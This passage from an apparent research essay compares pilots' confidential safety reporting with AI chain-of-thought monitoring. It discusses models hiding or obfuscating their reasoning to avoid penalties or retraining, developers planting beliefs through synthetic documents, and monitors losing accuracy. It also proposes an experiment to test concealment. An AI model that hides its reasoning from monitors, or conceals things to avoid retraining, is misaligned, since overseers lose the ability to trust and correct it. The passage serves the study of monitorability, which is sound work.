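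### Promises and barriers

A reporting scheme for people fails if they don't believe its promise. In training, a barrier between the model's reasoning and the reward removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, whatever the model believes. But if the reasoning still affects the reward, training will select on it even if the model is told that its reasoning is private.

A model that acts on beliefs about its training may need an accurate promise that its reasoning won't be penalized, as well as a working barrier between detection and penalty. Otherwise it could hide its reasoning to avoid a penalty that doesn't exist, as the models in Haskins and colleagues' study seem to have done. Haskins and colleagues suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of the training data, or making models less able to control their reasoning. Keeping the documents out would be hard, because researchers publish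 them so that others can check their work. Even without them, a model may infer from experience that it is being monitored.

A truthful promise would also have to be narrow. Developers can promise that a model's reasoning won't lower its score, but they usually can't promise that it will have no other consequences, because they may respond by repairing a loophole, retraining the model or deciding not to release it. Even people find such distinctions difficult, as the pilots' union did in 1979. A model that cares whether it is retrained may hide things even if it understands that its score is safe.

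The model also has less reason than a pilot to believe what it is promised. NASA could make the FAA's promise credible because it held the reports and was a separate agency. A developer both makes the promise and runs the training, and the two experiments with synthetic documents show that it can also plant false beliefs. This helps the developer as long as models believe what they read. Højmark and colleagues worry that more capable models may notice edits to their beliefs. A model that knew of the practice would have good reason to doubt even a sincere promise.

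### Other differences between people and models

Pilots can refuse to report, and they can organise. Their unions helped to negotiate the rules for airline programmes, agree on acceptable cockpit observers and can withdraw their support if an airline breaks its promises. A model has no comparable power over its developer. It can't refuse to be trained, and if its reasoning affects the reward after the developer promised it wouldn't, nobody with an interest in that promise is there to complain. The developer's own checks and outside auditors have to enforce the promise, as unions do for pilots.

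Penalties also spread differently among people and models. One pilot's punishment affects her colleagues only if they hear about it, and even then they may decide her case was unusual. A penalty in training changes the model's weights, which affects every later copy of that model, including copies that do different work.

Conduct and disclosure are also more closely connected in a model than in a person. An airline can discipline a pilot for a bad landing found in the recorder data without changing how she writes confidential reports, provided she trusts that the reports are kept separate from discipline. In a model, the same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so training pressure on the output can also change the reasoning, as *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* found.

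A chain of thought can become less informative even when there is nothing to hide. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to answer correctly with shorter reasoning. After 200 steps, its score for the completeness and readability of its reasoning had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on science questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a model to reason in the voices of different characters also made its reasoning less useful to a monitor. Internal detectors can similarly lose accuracy through the activation drift that *The Obfuscation Atlas* found.

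People's records can also get worse without any intent to conceal. A busy nurse writes shorter notes, and an expert may find it hard to explain a step that has become automatic. A promise of immunity is meant to remove a reason for hiding, so it doesn't improve notes that are short because the nurse was in a hurry.

### The case for the analogy and the case against it

Supporters of the analogy can point out that it predicted an effect that a theory based only on past reward would have missed. That theory implies that documents about a monitor should have no effect until the monitor changes the reward. Someone who knew about the pilots of 1975 would have been less surprised that the documents had an effect sooner. The o3 results suggest that this part of the analogy may become more useful as developers do more reinforcement learning, because the late checkpoint responded far more strongly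 to beliefs about the grader than the early one.

The analogy between people and models can also rest on selection, which doesn't depend on beliefs. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats firms, markets, evolution, pain and deep reinforcement learning as related examples of optimisation at several levels. On such a view, it is unsurprising that Kentucky's test scores and a penalised chain of thought both became worse measures, since in each case a process favoured whatever scored well. This supports a broad lesson about measures under selection pressure, but it is too general to predict how quickly a particular model will learn to hide.

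Turner's argument counts against the analogy because it implies that deterrence is often the wrong way to think about a penalty in training. The penalty changes the model directly, whether or not the model notices. Trust was central to the success of NASA's scheme, but it isn't a term in the formula that updates a model's weights. Someone who reasoned from the pilots' case might therefore put too much effort into reassuring a model and too little into checking what the grader receives.

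*Monitorability Is Trainable* raises a further objection. It treats the chain of thought as a representation that the model learns because it helps produce a good output. A monitor then reuses that representation for another purpose, which works only if training happened to preserve the information the monitor needs. In this account, a detail is often missing just because the task didn't require it. The paper's remedy is to reward informative reasoning, which is more like teaching someone to keep better notes than promising not to punish her.

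The objections are strongest for models whose behaviour doesn't depend much on what they believe about the grader, and weaker for models like the late o3 checkpoint. Developers can find out which kind they have, but not by watching ordinary training. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

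The method of opposite beliefs could be adapted to test concealment. A developer would train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders penalise incriminating reasoning and another on documents saying that graders ignore it, then give both copies tasks with a known hack. If the second copy disclosed much more, promising not to penalise such reasoning might help keep models disclosing, provided the promise was true and the models believed it. If both disclosed equally little, and the developer had confirmed that they had absorbed the documents, such a promise would probably be useless, and the developer would have to change the training itself.
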